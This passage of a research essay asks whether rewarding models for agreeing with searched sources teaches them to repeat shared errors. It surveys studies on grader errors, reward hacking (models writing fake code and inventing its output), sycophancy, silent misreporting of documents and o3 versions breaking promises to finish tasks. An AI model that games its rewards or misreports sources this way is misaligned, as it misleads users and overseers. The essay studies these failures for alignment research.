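Searching more widely reduces random error but not an error that most sources share. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for models that treat their own most common answer as correct. The same arithmetic applies to documents if we treat them as independent. If each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority of 11 documents is right about 75% of the time and the majority of 101 about 98% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the figures are about 25% and 2%. In 1954, consulting more textbooks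 would have made a grader more confident of the wrong number. Wang and colleagues note that a model generally can't detect a wrong majority without outside information, because a wrong majority looks as reliable as a right one.

### An experiment with deliberately flawed graders

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested how different types of grading error affect training. They used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 because the correct answer could always be known. They started with a perfect grader and added one kind of mistake at a time. Some mistakes were random, while others were systematic, so a model could learn to trigger or avoid them.

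The researchers trained two small open models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with 64 questions per step and four answers per question. Before training, about 20% of each model's answers were correct. The table gives the percentage of new sums that each solved on a single attempt after training.

| Mistake added to the grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
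| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random grading mistakes mostly delayed learning, although OLMo had not fully caught up by the end of training if the grader rejected half of its right answers. Systematic false negatives also caused little more than a delay, because the models stopped using the formatting that the grader rejected and kept solving the sums.

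Systematic false positives did much more damage. When the grader accepted near misses, almost every answer earned a reward by about step 50, so the reward did little to improve the models further. Egashira and colleagues call this a plateau. Rewarding the word "Certainly" had a similar effect, because the models learned to open with it and then usually reasoned correctly. When the rewarded word was "python", the models learned to write imitation computer code and invent its output, and their accuracy collapsed.

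To explain the difference, the researchers measured whether answers containing a trigger were better or worse than average by the perfect grader's standard. When the grader rewarded a common trigger, performance plateaued if answers containing it tended to be good and collapsed if they tended to be bad. The grader's overall error rate poorly predicted the outcome. A grader that accepted near misses on only one side of the right number initially made fewer mistakes than one that accepted them on both sides, yet it produced worse models.

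In a search-graded reward, the "trigger" is agreement with the documents. Answers that agree with good sources are much better than average, so this analysis predicts that accuracy will plateau rather than collapse. In the example of the 1,000 questions, the number of correct answers would level off near 970, or 97%. That would be a large improvement for a small model that invents half of its facts.

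Collapse is more likely when a model's own answers can change the consensus it is rewarded for matching. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes a model that was rewarded for matching its own most common answer to mathematics problems. It ended up answering "1" to almost all of them. Its reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. A fixed collection of documents prevents this particular loop because the documents don't change when the model agrees with them.

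### What if the only right answer is the one penalised?

The results on false negatives seem reassuring for true claims that sources contradict. A grader that rejects the correct answer "46" gives a false negative, and the models in the experiment coped with these very well. In an extreme test, Egashira and colleagues had the grader reject every right answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to use repetitive English words that fooled the program identifying the language. Both then improved at arithmetic.

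But this worked because the models could give the same right number in a form that the grader accepted. Rewording doesn't help with the chromosome question, because "46" contradicts the textbook however it is worded, in Chinese as much as in English. A model can avoid the penalty only by giving a different answer or not answering.

Egashira and colleagues recognise part of this limit. They write that if a grader rejects every answer in some domain, a model can at best plateau there, because it has no useful signal to learn from. The reassuring result does not carry over to the chromosome question, because the same grader that rejects "46" (a false negative) also rewards "48" (a false positive), which gives the model a wrong answer to learn.

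Zhu and Kang (2026) ran a closer test in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 12,769 mathematics problems with wrong reference answers, so the grader rejected right answers and rewarded a particular mistake. The wrong answers came from the same model's earlier attempts, which makes the setting similar to a mistaken consensus, because a language model trained on textbooks already tends to repeat their errors.

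Earlier studies reported that models learn almost as well from wrong answers as from right ones. Zhu and Kang rechecked the data behind that result and excluded 16.4% of it, mainly because many of the supposedly wrong answers were correct. On the cleaned data, the model trained on wrong answers scored 9 percentage points lower on the MATH-500 test than one trained on correct answers, but its average reward during training was 149% higher. The grader was rewarding mistakes the model already tended to make, which Zhu and Kang call a confirmation bias loop.

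The loss grew with the share of wrong reference answers, from 1.5 points when 10% were wrong to 9.8 points when all were. If facts behaved like mathematics, a 3% error rate in the sources would barely lower a model's average score. But the model was tested on other problems, with correct answer keys, so the scores measure damage to general ability. They don't measure how often the model learned to repeat the wrong answers it was trained on, which are the answers that matter most for a search-graded reward.

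### Do mistakes on different questions add up?

The example with eight answers makes the effect on a single question look larger than it usually is, because a training step combines many questions and changes weights that all of them share. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) found that, for mathematics problems in batches of 64 to 128 questions, less than 1% of the change in the model's output on a given question came from that question's own rewards. The rest came from the other questions in the batch.

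One wrong reward therefore does little by itself, and the effect of many depends on whether they push the model in a common direction. Wilson and colleagues compared updates based on faulty rewards with those that correct rewards would have produced, using a score of 1 for the same direction, 0 for an unrelated one and negative values for an opposing one. The score stayed at about 1 when they reversed 20% of the rewards at random, but fell to 0.29 when they chose the same share by a rule based on the length of the answer. When they reversed 31% with that rule, the score was −0.13, so the model was moving away from correct answers.

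Most mistakes in published sources concern unrelated facts, such as a chromosome number or the date of a battle. But when the model has evidence against the sources, every such mistake rewards it for ignoring that evidence. I expect this shared effect to survive in a large batch even if the unrelated effects cancel, though nobody in these studies measured it. Wilson and colleagues name widely held misconceptions as a case in which rewards based on agreement should fail. They also expect trouble when training returns to the same questions many times.

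### Learning what the evaluator believes

A deeper problem is that two quite different models can earn the same reward. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show. Developers train a second part of it, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Human evaluators watch the video and grade the reporter's answers.

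Training could produce a reporter that translates what the system knows about the vault into plain language, which Christiano, Cotra and Xu call the direct translator. It could also produce a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the video would believe and says that. When the video shows what happened, both give the same answers and get the same score. If a thief replaces the diamond and tampers with the camera, the direct translator reports the theft and the human simulator says that the diamond is safe. Astral Codex Ten makes the same point about a model that answers questions, noting that even training on a flawless list of answers does not favor telling the truth over saying what the questioner thinks is true.

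Under a search-graded reward, a model that predicts what the sources say is the equivalent of the human simulator. On the 970 questions where the sources are right, it scores the same as a model that reports its own best-supported answer. On the other 30, it scores higher whenever the other model answers correctly. Christiano and colleagues recognise that any mistake by the evaluator favours the simulator, but they mostly set such mistakes aside to study the case where the simulator and the honest reporter score the same. In their example, if 10,000 training examples are enough to produce an honest reporter, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 is tolerable. At a 3% error rate, 300 of those examples would favour the simulator.

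They are fairly optimistic about reducing evaluators' errors. Developers could penalise only answers that are clearly worse than an alternative, train an AI critic to point out possible mistakes, or recheck examples that influence the model surprisingly strongly. These methods work best when a more careful look would expose the error. In 1954, rechecking the literature would have turned up decades of studies reporting that humans have 48 chromosomes, so an evaluator would have needed to examine cells to find the error.

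The Alignment Research Center, which published the 2021 report, offered prizes for solutions and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* describes the main families of proposals and a counterexample to each. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers change when the world changes but the video does not. A simulator could pass by choosing at random among the events that would fit the video. Another was to reward answers that help a second AI system with some task, but a reporter could hide useful information in its choice of words. These counterexamples show that the proposals can fail in the worst case, but not that ordinary training usually produces a simulator.

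Some evidence suggests that training can make models follow their graders. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They trained copies on one of two sets of invented documents. The first set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and the second described one that rewarded honesty. A late version broke an explicit promise in order to finish a coding task 87% of the time with the first set and 9% with the second. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. However, the study tested a conflict between a grader and a developer, with no sources involved, and a model could learn to repeat textbooks without having any idea of a grader.

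A model may learn the truth more easily than an evaluator's scattered mistakes. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) point to earlier experiments in which strong models trained by weaker ones avoided some of their teachers' errors. They expect this to work less well for systematic errors, so they propose telling the model during training how reliable its evaluator is. After training, developers would ask it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator.

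They tested this on one-digit sums, with a model that had to judge whether a user's answer was correct. The reward for wrongly agreeing with the user varied from 0.5 to 1.5, and a label in the prompt described how suggestible the evaluator was. A model trained without labels accepted 47.9% of wrong answers. When trained with labels and tested with one describing a strict evaluator, the model accepted 21.6% on average, although three of the nine training runs failed to improve. Correctly rejecting a wrong answer always earned a reward of 1, which was more than the stricter evaluators gave for agreeing with it. In contrast, grading against any 1954 textbook would have given no reward for "46", the correct number of human chromosomes. To use the method with search-graded rewards, developers would have to add questions on which a model earns more by correcting a weak source than by repeating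 it.

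## Do language models follow sources against their own better answer?

Many language models abandon a correct answer when one line in the prompt attributes a wrong answer to a trustworthy source. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, tested this with two-option trivia questions, such as whether the moon Ophelia orbits Uranus or Saturn. Eight models answered each question with and without a note that began "According to the verified source, the answer is" and gave the wrong option. The flip rate is the share of originally correct answers that became wrong when the note was added.

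| Model | Wrong answers without the note | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 9.4% | 87.5% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 53.2% | 82.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 18.2% | 82.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 22.9% | 65.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 10.0% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 25.1% | 44.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 44.7% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 3.1% | 0.6% |

Qwen3.5 moved Ophelia from Uranus to Saturn, and OLMo-3.1 cut the number of human ribs from 24 to 22.

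Gemini-3.1-Pro hardly ever changed its answer. The scoring program could read only 77% of its responses, compared with more than 90% for every other model. Kumar and Chopra still treat the result as real because the same prompts led the other seven models to change their answers. They can't explain it because Google doesn't let outsiders examine the model's internals.

Every version of the note named the same wrong answer, but the models gave that answer more often when the note sounded more authoritative. In all five open models, "One source suggests the answer might be" had the weakest effect and the wording that cited a verified source had the strongest. Gemma-4's share of wrong answers rose from about 13% with the hedged wording to 67% with the most authoritative one. Qwen3.5 gave the wrong answer 85% of the time with the usual note, but 41% of the time when Kumar and Chopra put the claim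 inside a block of retrieved documents.

Every flip in this experiment is a mistake, because the flip rate counts only questions on which the model was right and the source wrong. Following the source can still be a good policy. OLMo-3.1 was wrong on 53% of two-option questions without any note, slightly worse than guessing, so many of the correct answers it gave up were probably lucky guesses. Even Grok-4.20, which got about 91% right unaided, would do better by always following a source that was right 97% of the time. A flip is more worrying when one sentence outweighs overwhelming evidence, which the model presumably has about ribs, but the flip rates don't separate these cases from guesses.

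### Is this just agreement with the user?

Developers already train models against sycophancy, but a model can pass a test for sycophancy and still repeat a wrong answer from a "verified source". Kumar and Chopra replaced the note with a user's remark, "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure the answer is", followed by the same wrong option. For GPT-OSS, the source raised the share of wrong answers by 79 percentage points, and the user's remark raised it by 21. For Grok-4.20 the changes were 80 and 1, and for GPT-5.4 they were 35 and −3. The difference was much smaller for Qwen3.5, and OLMo-2 responded about equally to both.

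Kumar and Chopra then looked inside the open models. As a model reads a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The difference between the average activations with and without a source's note gives a direction v in the space of activations. To remove that direction from an activation h, they computed

h′ = h − (h · v) v, where v has length 1.

They built another direction from the user's remark in the same way. The table shows how much removing each direction changed the models' agreement with wrong answers, in percentage points.

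| Model | Direction removed | Agreement with a wrong source | Agreement with a wrong user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1 | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1 | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

The source and user directions are almost parallel, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, but removing them has different effects. The difference is clearest in GPT-OSS and only partial in OLMo-3.1, where removing the source direction reduced agreement with users slightly more than removing the user direction did. The method failed on two models. In OLMo-2, removing a direction for the model's general assistant persona worked as well as removing the source direction, and in Gemma-4 the fitted direction hardly affected the answers.

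A stricter test left the prompt unchanged and altered only the activations at the words that identified the speaker. Shifting them from "source" towards "user" closed 55–61% of the gap between the two kinds of agreement. This is good causal evidence that the finished models' internal record of who made a claim affects whether they accept it. It doesn't show which part of training produced this effect.

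Removing a broader "authority" direction cut Qwen3.5's agreement with wrong sources from 42.7% to 5.2%, with no detectable loss on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. But Kumar and Chopra did not check whether the altered model could still use information from a correct source. If it couldn't, the change would make the model less accurate on questions where the source is right and the model's own answer is wrong.

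### What happens when users doubt the consensus?

A model that changes its answer because of a note might also change it for a sceptical user. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, Cheon (2026) asked three small open models about climate change, vaccines and evolution while varying how much doubt the user expressed. The usual worry is that a model will respond with false balance, presenting a settled question as an open debate.

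On single questions about climate, none of the models abandoned the consensus position when the user was sceptical. Llama-3.1-8B became more insistent, with its rate of phrases asserting the consensus rising from 0.066 for a neutral user to 0.185 for a strongly sceptical one. A separate judge compared pairs of Llama's answers and found the reply to the sceptic more assertive in 63.6% of them. Qwen2.5-7B softened its tone but kept its position, and Mistral-7B barely changed.

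Cheon concludes that Mistral held steady largely because it didn't detect the doubt in sceptical prompts, so its steadiness may not be a strength. Cheon trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to tell sceptical prompts from neutral ones. The probes were right every time with Llama and Qwen but only 72% of the time with Mistral.

Support for the consensus was also weaker in other cases. Llama's rebuttals of vaccine myths became weaker when the user was sceptical. Over five turns of increasing pressure about climate, its corrections of myths became firmer by 0.50 points, while its statements of plain fact weakened by 0.38 points. Averaging the two hid most of the change.

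These users expressed doubt but gave no evidence, so a model that kept to the consensus was right to do so. The experiment didn't test whether the same models would have changed their answers for a user with good data. Llama's behaviour gives some reason to doubt that they would, because it asserted the consensus more strongly when users were sceptical, and it should not have, since a user's scepticism is not evidence for the consensus.

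### Documents that a model disagrees with

Models sometimes override a document. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents, each presented as the result of a large study, and had models summarise them. The documents in a pair were identical except that one made a claim the models accept and the other made a conflicting claim. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim as written, with or without a separate disclaimer.

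Every model was less faithful to the claims it rejected, by between 3.8 and 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap and reported 66.7% of those claims as written. Some models reversed a document's claim without saying so, which is worse than refusing or hedging because a reader would believe the document had reached the opposite conclusion. The 70-billion-parameter version of the open model Tulu 3 did this in 46.9% of summaries on health misinformation, social bias and similar topics.

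The gap was close to zero on subjective topics and frontier science, where models had no firm answer of their own. When Zahraei and colleagues asked for a one-sentence answer instead of a summary, the average gap for open models was 30.6 points on the safety topics and 9.5 on ordinary facts and mathematics.

This is a failure to report a source correctly, not a refusal to agree with it. Zahraei and colleagues did not test graders, but the problem could also affect them, because they are usually language models that read documents. If a search returned the one paper that supported a contrarian claim, a grader with this problem might misreport the paper's contents.

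Their study gives stronger evidence about cause than the others because they trained models themselves. They ran the Tulu 3 training process on an 8-billion-parameter model with and without safety data. Leaving the data out made the final model 7.5 points more faithful on safety topics, but the overall gap shrank only from 21.8 to 20.2 points. In another run, they changed the preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, so that faithful summaries of rejected claims counted as better. The gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. These results suggest that changing what training rewards can change how a model treats a document it disagrees with, though the runs varied safety data and preferred summaries, not rewards for agreeing with search results.

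Models deferred much more to medical evidence. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took 203 clinical questions and the trial reports that answer them. They replaced the real treatment throughout both with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object or a toxic substance. A model might then read that heroin had improved patients' health, or be asked to compare a SIM card with a standard treatment.

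Nine models chose between "higher", "lower", "no difference" and "uncertain". Without the trial reports, they chose "uncertain" more often when the treatment was absurd. With the reports, they mostly gave the answer that had been correct for the real treatment, and did so confidently. Telling the models to be sceptical helped only a little, since absurd treatments raised each model's rate of "uncertain" by less than 13 points on average. One model suggested that "SIM card" might mean a flat material, possibly one that the body can absorb.

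The questions asked what was true "given these studies", so an answer that followed the studies was partly a correct report of them, however absurd it looks. Real trials also sometimes overturn accepted medical answers, so a model that dismissed every surprising trial would make mistakes too. Mo and colleagues agree that models should generally follow the evidence they receive, but they object that these models did so without a caveat even when the treatment was poisonous.

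The two document studies conflict less than they seem to. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the largest gap, reported two-thirds of the claims it rejected. Both studies also tested Llama 3.1 8B, which had a gap of only 7.2 points in the summaries. The remaining difference could come from the topics, the task or the other models, most of which differed between the studies.

A bigger limitation of all four studies is that the model's own answer was almost always the consensus answer. For example, every reference book lists Ophelia as a moon of Uranus, and SIM cards are not a medical treatment. The experiments show whether a model will abandon the consensus in response to a note, a sceptic or a document. None of them gave a model good evidence for a true claim that most sources reject. Anyone with clear counts of 46 human chromosomes in 1954 was in that position.

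They also put the pressure in the prompt, where the model could see it. Under the two search-graded rewards described earlier, only the grader sees the documents, and it would have marked "Saturn" wrong. A high flip rate therefore doesn't show that a model has learned to follow the consensus, and training on a search-graded reward might make a model more resistant to a false note.

### Can a model filter out errors in its training text?

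A model can learn a shared mistake before any grader scores its answers. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The wrong solutions contained random errors in some training sets and all followed the same false rule in others.

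The natural test is to check whether the model finds the correct solution more likely than a wrong one, but this exaggerates its preference for the truth. Suppose a model gives half its probability to the correct solution and divides the other half among ten wrong ones. The correct solution beats each of them by ten to one, although the model considers an error just as likely as the truth. Krestnikov therefore added up all the wrong solutions that the error generator could have produced:

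share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(each possible wrong solution)).

A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50%. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0%, so it had partly filtered them out. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, it scored 48.8%, or 49.3% on problems where both solutions had the same length, which shows no preference for the truth. Smaller models showed no preference on this collection even when the errors were random, although their scores on this measure tend to be too low.

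The one exception was a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a problem and left the rest of the working correct, which gave a share of 55.6%. Krestnikov has no explanation for this result. Two experiments designed to confirm the theory in the paper's title, that models favour truth because it is easier to compress, turned out to measure how widely the wrong answers were spread. Krestnikov has withdrawn the claims that rested on them.

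Repetition had a large effect when the errors were consistent. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and when 80% did, it preferred the false solution in 90% of pairs. Random errors had less effect. When they outnumbered correct solutions by four to one, the model still gave the correct solution 36% of the probability, compared with the 20% that frequency alone would predict.

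Egashira and colleagues found a similar contrast between random and systematic mistakes by a grader. This implies that scattered misprints in published sources are less of a threat than a mistake that everyone repeats. The claim that humans have 48 chromosomes was a mistake that everyone repeated, and hardly any text contradicted it. But Krestnikov's models were tiny by commercial standards and were trained almost entirely on synthetic mathematics. A large model trained on text about cell preparation and microscopy has other evidence to draw on, and Krestnikov makes no claims about such models.

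### Do truth probes detect truth or common belief?

A model could state the consensus even though its activations contain evidence for a better answer. Developers might then recover that answer with a truth probe, a classifier that uses activations to separate true statements from false ones.

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced a way to read answers from a model's activations without using labels for which statements are true. The method takes pairs of statements that differ only in the answer, one true and one false, and looks for a direction in the activations that separates them. Its answers were right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% when the researchers asked the models directly. Activations could also be more reliable than outputs. When misleading text preceded the questions, the accuracy of readings from the later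 part of one model fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, while readings from the earlier part stayed about as accurate.

The paper asks in what sense such a direction represents truth, since the direction only has to predict the right labels. A direction that tracked what most people believe would predict nearly the same labels. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) suggests another possibility, that probes detect the model's own belief, which may be wrong. In its experiments, the probes' readings predicted whether a model would take back its answer.

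In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures such as Darwin and applied probes to claims that people of the time accepted but we now reject, for example that light travels through a "luminiferous aether". On their scale, 0 is the average reading for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

A model's answers can change a lot while the probe's reading barely changes. Training Llama 3.3 70B to speak in character made it adopt the figure's identity in 98% of its answers but raised the probe's reading for the outdated claims by only 0.05. A more thorough form of character training raised it by 0.124. For comparison, emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general, raised the readings for false claims about historical atrocities and their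 perpetrators by 0.28.

That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to find knowledge a model doesn't express. But this study counted a statement as true if it is accepted today, so the probe could distinguish Victorian from modern physics by tracking either the truth or the modern consensus. Sturgeon and colleagues grant that it might reflect something else, such as how well a statement fits with others or how likely it is to appear in text.

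*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) discards every question on which the model's normal answer differs from the accepted truth. This is reasonable for a study of lying, since a model can't lie about something it doesn't know, but it also removes the questions that could show whether a probe tracks what the model believes or what is true. To test this, researchers would need true claims that most of the training text denies but for which the model has seen good evidence. None of these studies used such claims.

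### Do strong models copy a weak supervisor's errors?

A grader that relies on published sources is a weak supervisor wherever the model's own answer is better than the sources' answer. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (OpenAI, 2023) studied a version of this problem by training a larger model on a smaller model's labels, mistakes included. A GPT-4-level model trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model became much more accurate than the smaller model and closed a substantial part of the gap in ability between the two.

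The students still copied some of the supervisor's mistakes. They often agreed with the supervisor more frequently than the supervisor was right. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it 80% of the time, at least 10% of the student's answers must repeat an error. Larger students repeated fewer of these errors.

Longer training could make the copying worse. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping when accuracy peaked recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap on language tasks, but finding the peak required correct labels, which a developer in this position wouldn't have. Rewarding the student for confident predictions, even when they contradicted the supervisor, was a practical alternative that substantially reduced the copying of mistakes.

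The paper warns that its results may be too optimistic when the supervisors are human. Large models learn from human writing, so human mistakes should be easier for them to imitate than a small model's mistakes. The warning applies even more strongly to published sources, because a model has usually read many of the documents that a search-based grader would retrieve and can predict their mistakes well.

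Later work tries to explain why students improve on their supervisors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) points to complementary knowledge. A student that starts at 60% accuracy can learn from a supervisor at 70% and reach 75%, because each can answer questions the other can't. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists other proposed explanations, including the student's greater capacity and ending training before the student learns the supervisor's errors. In the mathematical model of *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), a student can filter out a supervisor's random noise, but the supervisor's blind spots limit what the student learns.

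Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, extend the theory to several supervisors. They prove, for a simple class of linear learners, that a student inherits the errors it can represent and filters out the rest. Comparing the supervisors does not reveal an error they share. In one example, two possible worlds produce the same labels, but training on the first supervisor's labels makes the student less accurate than that supervisor in one world and more accurate in the other. The two worlds can be told apart with a set of verified answers, but not with any amount of unlabelled data.

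The point about shared errors doesn't depend on the type of learner, so it applies to language models even though they are not linear learners. It applies equally to the textbooks of 1954.

### The missing experiment

A brief search found no experiment that trains a model on a search-graded reward and then tests it on true contrarian claims. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* trains models on such a reward. Its grader's scoring rules make no exception for an answer that explains why a retrieved document is wrong, so the training creates a clear incentive to drop such answers. But the researchers tested their models on questions with accepted answers, so they could not see whether the models dropped them.

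The cause of the deference that Kumar and Chopra measured is still unknown. They tested existing models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20, whose training is undisclosed. The models may have learned to trust a "verified source" from ordinary text, where such phrases usually precede true statements, or from being trained to answer from a supplied document. To isolate the effect of rewarding agreement with sources, researchers would have to train copies of one model with and without that reward, then compare them on claims for which the model has better evidence than the sources do.

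## How often are the sources wrong, and what happens when they reverse?

The example of 1,000 questions assumed that sources are right 97% of the time. Nobody has measured how often published sources in general are right, because that would require an independent way of knowing the right answers. Researchers have instead counted how often published answers change and how often they fail when retested. The rates range from under 1% to about 70%, mostly because the studies count different things.

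### Medical questions that reviewers answered twice

The international organisation Cochrane publishes systematic reviews, which gather the trials on a medical question and judge what they show together. It updates many of them when new evidence appears. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) turned 16,501 of these reviews into MedRevQA, a set of questions with verdicts of "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information".

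Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 of the questions more than once, and the verdict changed on 512 of them (33%). These 512 form a second set, MedChangeQA. Vladika and colleagues report how many old and new verdicts fell under each label, and we can work out the kinds of change from those totals. The old verdict was "not enough information" on 237 questions, and since every verdict in the set changed, all 237 must have moved to a definite answer. Another 160 questions must have moved from a definite answer to "not enough information", because that was their new verdict. The remaining 115 switched between "supported" and "refuted".

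| Change between reviews | Questions | Share of the 1,535 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,023 | 66.6% |
| From not enough information to a definite answer | 237 | 15.4% |
| From a definite answer to not enough information | 160 | 10.4% |
| Between supported and refuted | 115 | 7.5% |

The most common change was therefore to answer a question that the earlier review had left open. In 2011, for example, a review concluded that only large trials could show whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. The 2019 update concluded that they may, although the benefit may be small and the bacteria may become resistant.

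These changes affect a search-graded reward differently. The sources don't address the eventual answer before a gap is filled, but they contradict it before a full reversal. Where Cochrane later withdrew a definite answer, the earlier reward would have gone to a claim stated with more confidence than the evidence allowed.

The 7.5% figure can't be read as an error rate for medicine, because Cochrane tends to update a review when there is new evidence to add, so the updated questions are more likely than others to change. Across all 13,657 questions in MedRevQA, only 0.8% fully reversed, but that is probably too low, because most of those questions had a single review and couldn't show a change. The labels also contain some errors. Two annotators checked all 512 changed questions by hand, but the other labels came from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which got 92% right in a sample of 100.

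### Established treatments that failed a trial

Trials of treatments already in use give much higher rates. *A decade of reversal* (Prasad and colleagues, 2013) reviewed ten years of one leading medical journal and counted a reversal whenever an existing practice turned out to be no better than a lesser one. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) did something similar for 3,017 randomised trials. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* covers cancer journals from 2009 to 2018.

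| Study | Tests of established practice | Reversals | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues | 363 | 146 | 40% |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | 1,644 | 396 | 24% |
| Cancer journals | 495 | 64 | 13% |

These rates cover only practices that somebody thought worth testing. Nobody runs a large trial to find out whether insulin helps people with type 1 diabetes. Leading journals may also prefer surprising results, and many of the reversals rest on one trial. Herrera-Perez and colleagues dropped 19 candidate reversals because systematic reviews refuted them. Of the 396 that remained, 209 were confirmed by a review, 109 had an inconclusive review, and 78 had no review.

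Still, a model with some reason to doubt a source is in a similar position to the researchers who ran these trials, so the rates are a better guide for it than a general error rate. By the earlier arithmetic, a model gains by departing from its sources only if it is right more often than they are. In Prasad's count, 146 articles reversed the practice, 138 reaffirmed it and 79 were inconclusive. Leaving aside the inconclusive articles, someone who always predicted a reversal would have been right about as often as wrong. In the other two counts, reversals were a clear minority, although some of the remaining trials were inconclusive.

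So even doubts strong enough to justify a trial did not, by themselves, justify telling patients that the treatment doesn't work, which is a good argument for deference. But those doubts made an unqualified "it works" a poor answer, and neither search-graded reward is higher for an answer with a well-judged caveat.

### Findings that researchers tried to repeat

A grader that searches the web will often find a single paper instead of a review. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), a large team repeated studies behind 274 positive findings from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. The team used 13 methods to decide whether a new result matched the old one, and the success rates ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%, with a median of 49.3%.

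A failed replication does not prove the original claim false, because the new study can miss a real effect. The team also chose only positive results to repeat, and these tend to shrink when repeated because some were partly luck. But a grader that accepts a single positive paper as proof relies on a kind of evidence that fails to replicate about half the time.

Giving less weight to papers that are unlikely to replicate would help the grader. The same research programme, SCORE, tested whether AI systems can identify such papers. According to The New York Times (2026), their predictions were not entirely random but far from perfect.

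### One reversal, date by date

Stroke patients are at risk of blood clots in the legs, and for years hospitals put them in tight thigh-length stockings to prevent clots. According to Herrera-Perez and colleagues, doctors used compression stockings as early as the 1930s, and the stockings became common after a trial published in 2000. National stroke guidelines recommended them, although there was little trial evidence from people who had just had a stroke.

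In June 2009 *The Lancet* published a trial of compression stockings in about 2,500 stroke patients. Clots formed in 10% of those who wore the stockings and 10.5% of those who did not, while adverse events affected 5% of wearers and 1% of the others. In January 2010 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which issues guidance for hospitals in England, advised against the stockings for stroke patients. A Cochrane review that year also found the evidence did not support routine use.

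The table reconstructs what a search-based grader would have rewarded if somebody had asked whether the stockings prevent clots after a stroke.

| Date | What a search could find | Answer with the highest reward | Answer the evidence favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Guidelines recommending stockings | Yes | Perhaps, but barely tested in stroke patients |
| June 2009 | One new trial among years of older pages | Yes | No |
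| 2010 | New guidance and a new review, with older pages still online | Yes or no, depending on which pages come up | No |
| After the old pages drop out of the results | Mostly new guidance | No | No |

In 2008 a model had no evidence that would justify a flat "no", so deferring to the sources did little harm. Deferring became a problem in June 2009, when the best evidence began to conflict with most of the sources. Official advice in England caught up in about seven months, which is quick. Web pages can take much longer because nobody is obliged to update them.

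Vladika and colleagues searched Dolma, a public collection of text used to train the open OLMo models, for the titles of Cochrane reviews, and found that the titles of older reviews tended to appear more often. This is some evidence of how far old findings spread. The counts come from training text, and a search engine may favour newer pages, but it also has more old pages to choose from on a question that doctors have studied for decades.

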